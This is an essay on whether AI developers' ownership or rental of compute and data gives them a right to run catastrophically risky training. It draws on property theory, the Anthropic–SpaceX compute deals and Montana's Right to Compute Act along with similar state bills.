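# Do AI developers have a right to use their compute and data when the risk falls on everyone?

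## What do AI developers own, and what do they only control?

Training an advanced AI model takes compute and training data. Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity used for the calculation, and also the amount of calculation performed. Training data is the text, images, code and other material the model learns from. A few companies own or rent very large stocks of both, and some of their leaders have said publicly that the technology could kill a great many people. In 2023 the chief executives of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

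Suppose a company built a data center with its own money and all the required permits, and lawfully gathered a collection of text. It now wants to train a model that its own executives call dangerous. If they are right, the model would endanger people in every country, nearly all of whom have no dealings with the company. Does the company have a right to train it?

The natural argument for a right to use compute is that the company owns the machines, and people may use what they own. The strength of this argument depends on what ownership entitles an owner to do, and on whether the company owns the machines. Some of the largest developers rent much of their compute.

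### How compute and data become a model

A model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called weights. Software cuts the training text into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token, and the software measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The chips repeat this over trillions of tokens, and developers usually then train the model further by scoring its attempts at tasks. The product is a file of weights, and anyone who loads that file onto suitable chips has a working copy of the model.

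A common rule of thumb puts the compute for the main stage of training at C ≈ 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to predict each token and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 1 trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each managing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish in about five weeks.

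These three assets differ greatly as property. A cluster fills several buildings, and a creditor or court officer can seize it. The weights in the example, at two bytes each, would fit on a portable drive, and losing any one machine doesn't destroy them. The data a developer holds typically includes copies of works whose copyright belongs to other people, some of whom are in court over it.

### Ownership as a bundle

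Lawyers usually treat ownership as a bundle of separate entitlements, which one person can hold or several can share. The standard list comes from the jurist Tony Honoré's 1961 essay *Ownership*. Its eleven items include a full owner's rights to possess the thing (keep physical control of it and exclude others), use it, manage it by deciding who else uses it and how, take the income it earns, and sell, consume or destroy it. The owner's interest also has no end date and passes to heirs, and nobody may simply expropriate it. Creditors can seize the thing for the owner's debts. When a lesser interest such as a lease ends, the tenant's rights return to the owner.

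The remaining item is a duty to prevent harm. An owner must not use the thing to harm others, or let anyone else do so. In Honoré's example, a car's owner may drive it freely, but may not run down a neighbor with it or lend it to someone else for that purpose.

Honoré counted this duty as part of ownership, alongside the benefits. A developer who argues "it is ours, so we may run it" is therefore relying on a concept that already limits harmful use. The developer can still reply that it has harmed nobody yet and perhaps never will, and Honoré's list doesn't settle whether a mere chance of harm counts as harmful use.

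The word "right" also needs clarifying. The American law professor Wesley Hohfeld argued in 1913 that lawyers used it for four different legal relations, each with a definite consequence for someone else.

A developer has a liberty-right to do something when it has no duty not to do it. This doesn't oblige anyone else to help or even to stand aside. Two developers are both at liberty to bid for the last batch of chips, and neither wrongs the other by winning. A claim-right places a duty on someone else. For example, a data center's owner has a claim-right that strangers not cut its cables. A power is the ability to change who owes what to whom, as a seller does by selling and a landlord does by giving notice. An immunity is protection from someone else's power, such as a constitutional bar on confiscation.

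People often prove one of these and then assume another. Nearly everyone will agree that a saboteur who smashes a company's servers violates its claim-right. It does not follow that the company was at liberty to train the model on those servers, because it may have owed other people a duty not to. Even if the company had that liberty, it would not necessarily be immune from a legislature taking it away.

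### One rented cluster

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents part of its compute from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX gained two data center clusters in the Memphis area, Colossus and Colossus II, when it absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in 2026. Early press reports described the deal with Anthropic as a three-year lease at $1.25 billion a month. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* later reported Musk's account that SpaceX had committed to 180 days, that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice after that, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term.

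The terms appear in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus it filed in June 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic gets about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation. It pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months. After three months either party may give 90 days' notice, so either could end the deal about six months after it began. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data.

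The two companies have since enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a newsletter analysis by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compares SpaceX's terms with those Anthropic disclosed on October 26, when it filed for its own share sale. Anthropic has now agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion under two agreements that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. The agreements' non-cancelable periods end in January and March 2027, after which the 90-day clause applies to both sides as before.

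There is another layer of ownership behind SpaceX. Fortune (2026) reported in May that an xAI subsidiary leases GPUs from Valor, the investment firm of Antonio Gracias, through three leases worth about $20 billion. If some of Valor's chips are in Anthropic's share of the clusters, the entitlements divide roughly as shown below. The prospectus specifies several of them, and the others follow from how leases ordinarily work.

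| Entitlement | Chip owner (Valor) | Cloud provider (SpaceX) | Developer (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | None during the lease; a route to recovery on default | Holds the machines and the buildings | None; works remotely |
| Use | None during the lease | Whatever it has not rented out | Runs its own work on the rented share |
| Management | Little | Chooses the tenants | Chooses what to train and run |
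| Income | Lease payments | Anthropic's monthly fee | Revenue from its models |
| Transfer | Can sell the chips, subject to the lease | Can rent capacity to others | Can sell or license its models, but not the chips |
| Duty to prevent harmful use | Weak, since it controls little | Covers its own use and its choice of tenant | Strongest, since it decides what runs |

The last row applies Honoré's idea, not current law. It assumes that the duty falls on whoever has control, which a critic could dispute because the chip owner profits from the use and chose to finance it.

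Even ownership of the chips can be described in more than one way. Valor is the lessor, but SpaceX tells investors that it owns and operates the clusters. According to JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall*, the auditor PwC concluded that the xAI subsidiary had kept operational control and that Valor was therefore in substance a secured lender, and about $9 billion of the obligations went onto SpaceX's balance sheet as debt.

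A later deal separates ownership from control even further. Morales (2026), in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*, describes a five-year lease under which another company buys the chips and SpaceX makes quarterly payments to use them. It is a "hell-or-high-water" lease, meaning SpaceX must pay whatever happens. The lenders worry that SpaceX, which plans data centers in space, might launch the chips into orbit, where the lessor would still own them but nobody could retrieve them.

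Ownership and control are also split within SpaceX. Public shareholders own part of the company, but Musk would hold about 82% of the votes after the sale, by the prospectus's estimate, and could choose most of the board.

In Hohfeld's terms, Anthropic has a claim against SpaceX for the capacity, a liberty as against SpaceX to run its own work there, and a power to end the arrangement. Once the initial periods are over, Anthropic has no immunity from SpaceX's power to do the same. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX told US securities regulators in June that if the agreements ended, it could easily pass the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

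All of this applies only between the two companies, and their contract cannot release either of them from a duty to anyone else. If Anthropic owed the residents of Lisbon a duty not to train a certain model, SpaceX could not waive that duty.

But renting does not make the developer's case much weaker than owning would. A tenant has a claim against burglars just as a homeowner does, and a developer that has paid for capacity can fairly object if outsiders interfere with it for no good reason. Renting does change who else can stop a dangerous project. The 90-day clause looks too slow to help, since the five-week training run in the earlier example would be over well before the notice expired, and Anthropic would leave with the weights. Cloud contracts commonly also let a provider suspend a customer who breaks its usage rules, which is much faster if the provider knows what the customer is doing.

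### How large the holdings are

SpaceX put the two Colossus clusters at about 1 gigawatt in June 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and believes they are the largest AI training clusters on Earth. By September, the research group Epoch AI put the campus at 1.29 gigawatts and 670,000 AI chips, with a modeled capital cost of $48.7 billion, according to *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported in July that SpaceX plans to eventually have 1 million GPUs there and has signed Google as another customer.

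Anthropic shows that a developer can control a lot of computing power while owning few machines. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a report by Cape Fear Advisors, reconstructed its supply deals in July from other companies' filings and press reports. Google had agreed to supply up to a million of its own chips, and Amazon's deal was worth close to $100 billion. A separate financing vehicle with about $35 billion of debt had bought Google chips to lease to Anthropic. Anthropic also had a 20-year lease on a 401-megawatt campus in Kentucky, due for delivery in 2027 and 2028. OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 suggest a similar arrangement, with close to half of its $34 billion in costs going to Microsoft, which is also one of its investors.

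*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported from the company's revised filing that Anthropic's commitments of every kind came to about $895.4 billion by November. That figure overstates what Anthropic holds, because about $213.8 billion of it can be terminated or depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or permits. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes likewise distinguished capacity under contract from capacity that has power, permits and a connection.

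Alphabet, Google's parent, designs chips, rents them to developers, trains its own Gemini models and holds a large stake in Anthropic.

### Costs that land on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who took no part in the decision. Spending on this scale affects nearly everyone somehow, so this definition is too broad to support a complaint on its own. Economists distinguish real externalities, which affect people directly, from "pecuniary" ones, which affect them only through prices.

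Memory chips are a good example of a price effect because data centers and phones both need them. Suppose AI companies buy so many that the price of a $300 phone goes up by $90. The buyer loses the $90, but most of it is a transfer to companies along the supply chain, and the higher price gives memory makers a reason to expand.

Higher memory prices can still be a serious matter, because if the cheapest phones become too expensive to make, the people who go without will mostly be poor. Economists also recognise cases, such as markets dominated by a few sellers, in which price effects lower total welfare as well as moving money around. These are decent reasons for a government to act, but weak grounds for saying that a developer who buys memory for a data center has violated a phone buyer's rights, since nobody has a claim to buy memory at last year's price and the developer was free to bid.

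Exhaust from a power plant is different because it gets into the air regardless of what anyone pays. *How AI is powered* (Better Data Center Project, 2026) reports that data centers have plans for 177 gigawatts of their own gas generation, enough for 65% of American homes, and that Anthropic alone could emit 32 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2028. The Anthropic estimate is based on the company's compute commitments, and some of that compute may never run, so the true figure could be lower. These emissions are a real externality whatever the amount. The danger from a model is one too, because if a model helps someone release a pathogen, the harm doesn't reach the victims through higher prices.

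A risk is diffuse when it spreads over very many people, when several parties add to it, or both, so that no single victim or culprit stands out. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, social collapse or human extinction. A risk can be diffuse without being catastrophic, and a simple calculation shows how much this difference matters.

If pollution gives each of 8 billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying, about 8,000 people will almost certainly die, though nobody may ever learn which deaths it caused. If a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same, but almost certainly nobody dies. The one-in-a-million figure is only for the arithmetic; estimates for advanced AI as a whole vary enormously, and many are far higher. A government can estimate the deaths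 from pollution afterwards and tax the polluter or change the rules, but if the training run kills everyone, nobody will be left to do either.

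## Does owning computers give a moral right to run anything on them?

A developer that wanted to defend a dangerous training run purely as an owner could argue in four steps:

1. The developer acquired its machines justly.
2. Owners may use what they own as they please.
3. So the developer may train any model it likes on those machines, and may release it.
4. So anyone who interferes has to justify the interference.

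A developer that rents its computers can make the same argument by saying it "acquired the use of its machines." The second step has a famous precedent in the work of the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who defined property as a person's "sole and despotic dominion" over a thing, to the exclusion of everyone else in the universe (quoted in Waldron and Penner, *Notes to Property and Ownership*, 2026).

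### Testing the argument

It is hard to dispute that the company acquired its chips justly, since it bought them from willing sellers at the market price. On Robert Nozick's libertarian account in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a holding is just if somebody first acquired it justly and each later owner got it by a just transfer. A strict follower of Nozick might doubt the company's ownership, because somebody may once have seized by force the land and ores used to make the chips. But the same doubt applies to every laptop and kettle, so it gives no special reason to question a developer's claim.

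Owning something does not give a person the right to use it however they please. Nozick himself gave the best-known example: the owner of a knife may leave it wherever he likes, but not in your chest. An old legal maxim, *sic utere tuo ut alienum non laedas* ("use what is yours so as not to injure what is another's"), expresses the same limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) notes that general rules of conduct limit an owner's liberty to use a thing, so a gun's owner may not shoot people with it.

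The encyclopedia adds that the rule against shooting people isn't strictly a property rule. It applies equally to someone who borrowed or stole the gun. But Honoré counted the duty to prevent harm as part of ownership. The disagreement matters little here, because on either view owning the gun is no defense to the shooting.

Owners may sometimes make other people worse off. In the encyclopedia's example, Jennifer owns a steel factory and may close it even if that devastates her workers and their town. They have a great deal at stake, but on the usual view of private property they have no right to have the factory kept open. The second step should therefore be revised to say that owners may use what they own in any way that doesn't violate other people's rights.

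With that repair, the conclusion follows only if we add a premise, that training and releasing this particular model violates nobody's rights, and owning the chips can't establish that. The developer can't reply that the run violates no rights because the developer was entitled to do it, since the argument was supposed to prove that entitlement. The premise might also be true of one use and false of another. A company might be able to train a model safely but not release it safely, because once it publishes the weights, it can't control what people do with them.

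Critics of the developer can't simply claim that any risk to others violates their rights, because almost anything people do with their property raises somebody's risk a little. In *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, Sobel discusses the difficulty this creates for libertarians: if people had very powerful rights against even trivial risks, such as the risk from planes overhead, nobody would have much liberty. Ownership doesn't determine how much risk counts as a violation.

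The final step, about interference, applies in both directions. *Locke and Nozick on the Justification of Property*, an essay on a libertarian website, concedes that a property right in a car or a piece of bread is a license to interfere coercively with anyone who would use it without permission. It concludes that defenders of property must justify their position too, though it holds that they can. The owner of a data center relies on police and courts to keep everyone else out, largely at public expense, so the public can reasonably ask what it is protecting.

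### What the main theories of property imply

Philosophers have defended private property for different reasons. Some of these reasons give owners more freedom to use their property dangerously than others do, and some place greater obligations on large owners than on small ones.

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* (1689) that God gave the world to everyone in common. He also argued that people own their own labor and make a thing theirs by mixing labor with it, at least if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso. Locke added that nobody may take more than they can use before it spoils. He did not require everyone's consent, because people would have starved waiting for it.

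Locke's example of a harmless taking was a man who drinks from a river and leaves a whole river for the next person. Compute is less like that river than most other things a developer uses. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts it with data and algorithms because hardware has a finite throughput, so two parties can't use the same capacity at the same time. If chip factories have sold their output well in advance, a company that reserves most of it doesn't leave as good for others, while the buyer of a single machine does. To that extent, Locke's proviso limits very large holders in a way that it doesn't limit small ones.

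The developer can reasonably reply that chips are manufactured, not found in nature, and that heavy demand pays for more factories. Locke thought productive owners add to the common stock. He said that someone who gets as much from ten enclosed acres as from a hundred wild ones has in effect given ninety acres to mankind. He also accepted that the invention of money led people to consent tacitly to larger possessions. Even his rule against letting goods spoil restricts the developer little. A company that left chips idle until they were obsolete would resemble Locke's man whose fruit rots in his store, but it could rent them out instead.

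Locke left much less room for dangerous uses. In *The Second Treatise of Government*, he wrote that people may dispose of their possessions as they think fit, but only "within the bounds of the law of nature". He held that this law forbids harming others in their life, health, liberty or possessions. He based property on everyone's right to preserve themselves, so using it to endanger everyone's preservation would defeat the purpose that justifies owning it.

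Nozick kept a weaker proviso. An acquisition is illegitimate if it leaves people who can no longer use the thing worse off, but losing the chance to acquire something doesn't count, and neither does facing a new competitor. The owner can also make the acquisition legitimate by compensating those who lose. But Nozick extended the proviso to later purchases and changes of circumstance. Nobody may buy up all the drinking water in the world, just as nobody may appropriate it all. And if every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes, even though he didn't cause the shortage.

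This would probably not limit a company that bought nearly all the world's advanced chips. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick's baseline is roughly how people would fare if all natural resources had stayed in common. That world would presumably have no advanced chips, so a scientist who cannot rent any is no worse off than they would be there. Nozick also described a medical researcher who makes a drug from easily available chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. The researcher deprives nobody, since others can buy the same chemicals. A developer's rivals can't get the same chips so easily, which weakens the parallel, but the low baseline still protects the developer. Critics can fairly object that a baseline this low would excuse almost any concentration of wealth.

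Nozick's theory is much harder on catastrophic use. His proviso also rules out using a holding, alone or in coordination with others, so as to push people below the baseline, and a person whom a model kills is below any baseline. He might have preferred to treat the killing as a plain violation of the victim's rights, since the proviso is mainly about depriving people of things. Either way, he would not have said that the danger *overrides* the owner's right. He thought an overridden right leaves a trace, whereas the water-hole owner never had a right to charge what he liked. In the same way, a developer would have no right to run the catastrophic model that the public then had to override. (Risky acts that may turn out harmless are a harder case, because in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* people who forbid them for their own security owe compensation for the disadvantages they impose.)

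The theory also rules out a defense that developers would probably want, because Nozick denied that benefits to some people can outweigh a sacrifice that others never agreed to make. He argued that there is no "social entity" that undergoes the loss and enjoys the gain, only separate people with one life each. A developer that relies on his theory therefore can't answer the family of someone killed by its model by pointing to the millions of people the model cured.

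A utilitarian can give that answer, and utilitarian defenses of property often draw on David Hume. Hume saw no natural bond between a person and a thing. He thought property was a convention that arose when people who had been fighting over possessions realized that each would do better by leaving the others' alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the resulting distribution may be thoroughly unfair, and that the case for accepting it is that it brings peace and lets people plan. This gives some real protection to a developer that has committed billions of dollars expecting to be able to run its machines. But people keep up the convention because each of them gains from it, and none of them gains from letting an owner put all their lives at risk.

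For a utilitarian, private ownership works well when most of the gains and losses from using the thing fall on the owner. It can fail when outsiders bear the losses. Suppose a training run would earn a company $2 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $10 billion, five times the profit, but the company still profits by going ahead if it bears none of that damage. Now suppose outsiders could also expect $15 billion of benefits. The run would then have an expected net benefit of $7 billion and be worth doing, though the company would have chosen it only for its own profit. On this view, a large holding matters because it can do more good and more damage, and because monopoly makes markets work worse.

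Immanuel Kant based property rights on freedom. He argued that people must be able to own things because otherwise they could not use them to pursue their purposes. A Kantian would therefore object to a state that banned private computers altogether. But anyone who claims a thing imposes a duty on everyone else without their agreement. Kant concluded that the claim is only provisional until a civil constitution settles who owns what on terms fair to all. Equal freedom also limits how owners may use their property. If one company's choice of training run can decide whether other people live, those people are hardly as free as the company.

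American law can settle for Americans who owns a cluster in Memphis, but the residents of Lisbon also bear the risk and share no constitution with the company. This does not by itself show that the company must stop, since factories and airlines also create dangers abroad. On the Kantian view, those involved have a duty to set up common rules. The duty is strongest for whoever imposes obligations and risks on the most people, usually the largest holders of compute.

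### Power over people who have no say

A few companies hold most of the compute for training advanced models. Their advantage tends to grow, because compute produces better models, which attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes. Researchers without industrial-scale machines may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies claim about their own systems. This matters for dangerous uses, because the public largely has to take a developer's word that a model is safe if hardly anyone else can check.

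Concentrated ownership may also keep other people poor, but this is less certain. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) compares two economic models. In one, compute is an ordinary input in fixed supply, and the rent its owners collect falls from 64.28 to nearly zero. In the other, compute puts a hard cap on how much the economy can process, and the rent rises from 445.50 to 606.53. Ownership of compute has a lasting effect on what people can access only in the second model, so the economic complaint depends on compute staying scarce.

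Republicans in political philosophy, of whom Philip Pettit is probably the best known today, have a complaint that doesn't depend on scarcity. They hold that you are unfree if someone else can interfere in your life at will, even if they never do, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By this standard, a company that can decide alone whether to run something that might kill you has power over you, however conscientious its staff are. An outside body that can inspect, object and stop the run would change that.

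The owner of one gaming computer has no such power, so here size does bring extra duties, chiefly to be open to inspection and to answer to someone. But size is only a rough guide, since a huge cluster that streams films endangers nobody, while a small one running stolen model weights might be dangerous. Competition between developers doesn't remove the problem either, because bystanders can't escape the risk by switching companies, as a distrustful customer can.

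Spreading compute around, the obvious remedy, may ease the problem but make oversight harder. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools publicly owned supercomputers across European countries and has been setting up "AI Factories" that offer capacity to European users. The same paper cites the argument that compute is unusually easy to govern partly because so few firms make the chips and the equipment behind them. Even if the number of those firms stayed the same, many more parties could gain the power to train dangerous models, and each new party would need watching.

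### The case for a liberty to compute

The arguments so far may seem to favor tight control, which many people think would be a disaster. In the United States, some of them have drafted "right to compute" bills, and Montana has enacted one. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, sets out the moral case in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). The case rests on four considerations, each worth taking seriously.

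Barkley describes the computer, like the abacus and the slide rule, as an amplification of human thought. If people may do any sum they like on paper, it seems odd that they should need permission to do it faster. This argument is persuasive for a student's laptop and for most research, but much less so for frontier training. If all 8 billion people did one operation a second by hand, the training run in the earlier example, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, would take them about 475 million years. A finished model can also write software and operate other machines, and freedom of thought has never covered everything that a thinker's inventions do.

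The presumption of liberty is a better argument. Barkley and Chinault want lawful computing presumed free unless the government shows a compelling reason for a narrow restriction. People can do countless harmless things with a computer, and nobody could prove each one harmless beforehand. Locke's point that people would starve while waiting for everyone's consent applies here too. Barkley and Chinault would rather punish harmful conduct than restrict computing capacity, and they worry that rules for giant developers would one day apply to a family's home server.

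The worry about precedent is reasonable, but a home computer performing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 38,000 years for that same training run. The word "lawful" causes more difficulty. Barkley and Chinault say that a right to compute is not a right to break the law, so their principle can't settle whether dangerous training should be lawful. And punishing harmful conduct afterwards works only if the courts survive the harm and there is still someone to prosecute.

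Restricting compute could also block valuable innovations that no regulator could have foreseen. Barkley and Chinault mention a Japanese bakery owner whose attempt to fix a checkout problem ended up helping cancer patients. Delay has victims too, and they are as hard to identify as the victims of a diffuse risk. If a cure arrives two years late, nobody can list the people it would have saved. Anyone who wants to restrict compute should have to take those people into account. But the bakery's invention did not put the world at risk, and a case for leaving most computing alone doesn't justify every training run. A delay usually postpones a benefit, while extinction would end all of them. Unpredictability also doesn't favor only one side, because regulators can't foresee every harm either.

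The last consideration is the danger of state power, which opponents of a right to compute should take most seriously. Barkley fears agencies with "sweeping discretion" over who may use computing power and on what terms. An official who can refuse compute can hold back a rival's research or a critic's newspaper. Milton Friedman argued that dissidents are safer when several private owners control the means of spreading ideas, because one owner will usually do business with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts computers among those means. Friedman also argued that private property gives people who own nothing a wider choice of employers.

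Friedman's argument depends on owners being reasonably independent of one another, and AI developers often aren't, since some rent computing power from their competitors or take investment from them. Legislatures can also narrow official discretion with published criteria, appeals to a court and limits that apply only to the very largest training runs. Even so, the fear of abuse holds up better against objections than the other three arguments do. A government might be right that a training run is too dangerous and still be unsafe to trust with the power to stop it. That is a reason to be very careful about who gets the power and under what checks, but it doesn't give the developer a right to impose the danger.

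### A presumption and a burden of proof

Owning computers gives a developer some moral right to decide how to use them. It doesn't have to justify running ordinary software on its own machines, and people who dislike AI may not sabotage them. Anyone who wants to restrict a use has to name the people whose rights it threatens and give evidence of the threat. Disliking the company or objecting to its wealth is not sufficient grounds.

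The amount of evidence needed to overcome the presumption should depend on what happens if the presumption is wrong. For a new photo editor, it makes sense to wait for proof of harm, because people can complain, sue and recover. For a model that might kill very many people, such proof would come too late, so well-founded fear has to be enough to require a justification from the developer. In the case that opened this discussion, the company's own executives say the model is dangerous. They know more about it than any outsider, so their warning is serious evidence and meets the initial burden. The company then has to show why the run would not violate the rights of the people it endangers, and owning the chips does not show that.

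## Can governments restrict private computing without violating property rights?

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, requires state and local governments to meet a very demanding standard before they restrict private computing. Elsewhere in the United States, a developer challenging a limit on its training runs would have to rely mainly on the federal Constitution. A property claim under the Constitution usually wins money at most, whereas a successful free speech claim can get the law struck down.

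### What Montana's Act protects

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) declares that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression include a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. That declaration doesn't bind the courts, which decide for themselves what the constitution means. The bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank, according to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*. The bill's sponsor, state senator Daniel Zolnikov, sits on the institute's board.

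The central clause requires any government restriction on people's ability to own or use "computational resources" privately for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest."

The Act defines computational resources to include almost anything, digital or analog, that helps people compute or handle information. The definition's examples include software, algorithms and machine learning, so it probably covers a model's weights too. The Act makes no distinction by size, so a gigawatt data center would qualify. It protects use by owners and their "invitees", and a developer that rents its chips could reasonably claim to be an invitee.

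*Right to compute* (2025), in the Montana Code Annotated, describes restrictions on computing with the words "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression." This could mean either that every restriction infringes those rights or that a challenger has to prove an infringement before the test applies. On the second reading, the Act adds little to what the constitution already protected.

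The test closely resembles strict scrutiny, which American courts normally reserve for laws that limit fundamental rights such as speech. The technology industry group NetChoice used that name for the same wording in its testimony on a later bill, *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026). Courts apply a much easier test to ordinary business regulation, which survives if it has some rational connection to a legitimate purpose.

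The Act gives four examples of compelling interests. Governments may make sure that AI-controlled critical infrastructure has a risk management policy, act against deception and fraud, protect people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and prevent or stop common law nuisances from physical data centers. A nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a neighbor's use of land, or with something the public shares, such as clean air. The nuisance example covers a data center's noise and exhaust but not what a model trained there might do. The list is open-ended, though, so a government can argue for other interests.

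The Act applies only to state and local bodies, so it does not limit the federal government. It says that it does not preempt federal law, which Montana had no power to do. Its text also covers statutes that the state legislature passes, but a later legislature can repeal or amend it, so in practice the Act mainly constrains agencies, counties and cities.

### How the shutdown requirement disappeared

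The Montana bill was stricter about AI in critical infrastructure when Zolnikov introduced it. It would have required anyone who let an AI system control such a facility to be able to disable that control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. Operators would also have had to annually test a plan for running the facility without the AI.

The enacted version requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator writes after deploying the system and which "considers" a recognized standard. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the same change. Lee writes in *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* that the Act requires humans to be able to take over in an emergency, but lawmakers had removed that requirement.

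Even the policy requirement is narrow, since it applies only to AI that makes, or substantially contributes to, a "consequential decision," a phrase the Act never defines. Lawmakers also changed the list of compelling interests to match. The introduced bill named an interest that an agency could have cited to require an off switch. Now the agency would have to persuade a court that the Act's general wording covers one.

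### Would preventing a catastrophe pass the test?

Preventing mass death is as compelling an interest as a government can have. The Act's preamble mentions technology leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing pose a high risk to public health and safety.

The phrase "demonstrably necessary" is harder to apply, because nobody can demonstrate a catastrophe that hasn't happened. American courts have been inconsistent about how much proof a prediction of harm requires. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to children because the state's studies showed only a correlation with aggression. A year earlier, in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court upheld a ban on giving even peaceful training to terrorist groups. It accepted that Congress and the executive sometimes have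 to act on informed judgment, without hard evidence. A developer challenging a restriction would cite *Brown*, and the government would respond with *Holder*. *Holder* fits catastrophic risk better, but it depended heavily on deference to federal officials in foreign affairs, which a county commission could not expect.

A restriction also has to be narrow. A ban on all large training runs would stop many harmless models and miss dangerous ones that developers make by modifying smaller systems. A court would ask whether secure storage, outside testing or limits on release would work just as well. A ban in Montana alone would also be hard to call necessary, because a company could train the same model in Wyoming. A court would be much more likely to uphold a requirement to test the largest models.

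Supporters of these laws want the test to be hard to pass. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a membership organization for state legislators, has published a model bill based on Montana's Act for other states to copy. In ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit*, Morabito (2026) writes that the model bill puts the burden of proof on government and makes agencies concentrate on "tangible, proven threats." Morabito denies that it is a "blank check" for technology companies, pointing to the listed interests. But the same toolkit warns lawmakers against relying on "hypothetical fears or science-fiction narratives." A judge who took that view would let governments act against fraud, which happens every day, but would make them wait for proof of a catastrophic threat before acting against it.

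The Act's protection also depends on how courts read "for lawful purposes." Suppose Montana bans training runs above a certain size. A judge would probably ask whether the training would be lawful if the ban did not exist. If "lawful" instead meant lawful under every law in force, the ban itself would remove the Act's protection. The Act would then never protect anyone, and courts avoid interpretations that leave a statute with no effect.

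That avoids the circularity, but the answer depends on what older law forbids. The Act gives no right to run a dangerous model if doing so would already be a public nuisance; otherwise, the ban has to pass the test. The word "purposes" also favors the developer, since a company that trains a model to sell office software has a lawful purpose even if the model would be dangerous.

### The bills in other states

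None of the comparable bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina, Virginia or Idaho is known to have become law. Arizona enacted a much narrower measure. According to MultiState, it stops local governments from restricting an individual's use of computing power at home.

New Hampshire considered a right to compute twice. A proposed constitutional amendment would have said that the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed," and would have bound the legislature as well as the towns. FastDemocracy's *Relating to the right to compute* (2025) records that the state House rejected it on January 7, 2026, after a committee voted 17–0 against it. The second proposal was an ordinary bill, the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026), which closely followed Montana's law but added a right to privacy and fixed its loose drafting. The General Court's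 docket shows that the House passed the bill in March and the Senate sent it for further study in May. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that it did not become law. NH Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) counted 96 public comments against the bill and 11 for it.

Ohio's bill had made less progress. A House committee approved an amended version in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but Ohio House's *House Bill 392* showed no floor vote as of August. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would require agencies and local governments, but not the legislature, to meet the test.

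The remaining bills stalled in committee. LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026) shows that South Carolina's bill had not moved by June 2026, five months after its introduction. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1521* (2026) would also have overridden local rules, but in February a committee put it off to the next session, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists it as dead. Idaho's 2025 bill would have gone further than Montana's. It would have banned laws with the "express or practical effect of constraining the development, training, or use of" AI, as quoted in Byte Back's *Idaho bill would prohibit AI regulation*. The bill was referred to a committee three days after it was introduced, and the Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill 1067* (2025) records no further action.

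Critics object mainly to who benefits from such laws, and some warn that it would chiefly be large corporations, as Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports. LSSC, a group that opposes state interference with local lawmaking, points out in *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) that most of the bills would hold towns and counties to a very high legal standard. A town with one lawyer would struggle to assemble the evidence that this standard, strict scrutiny, requires, while a company that can spend billions on chips could easily pay to contest that evidence.

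### When a restriction becomes a taking

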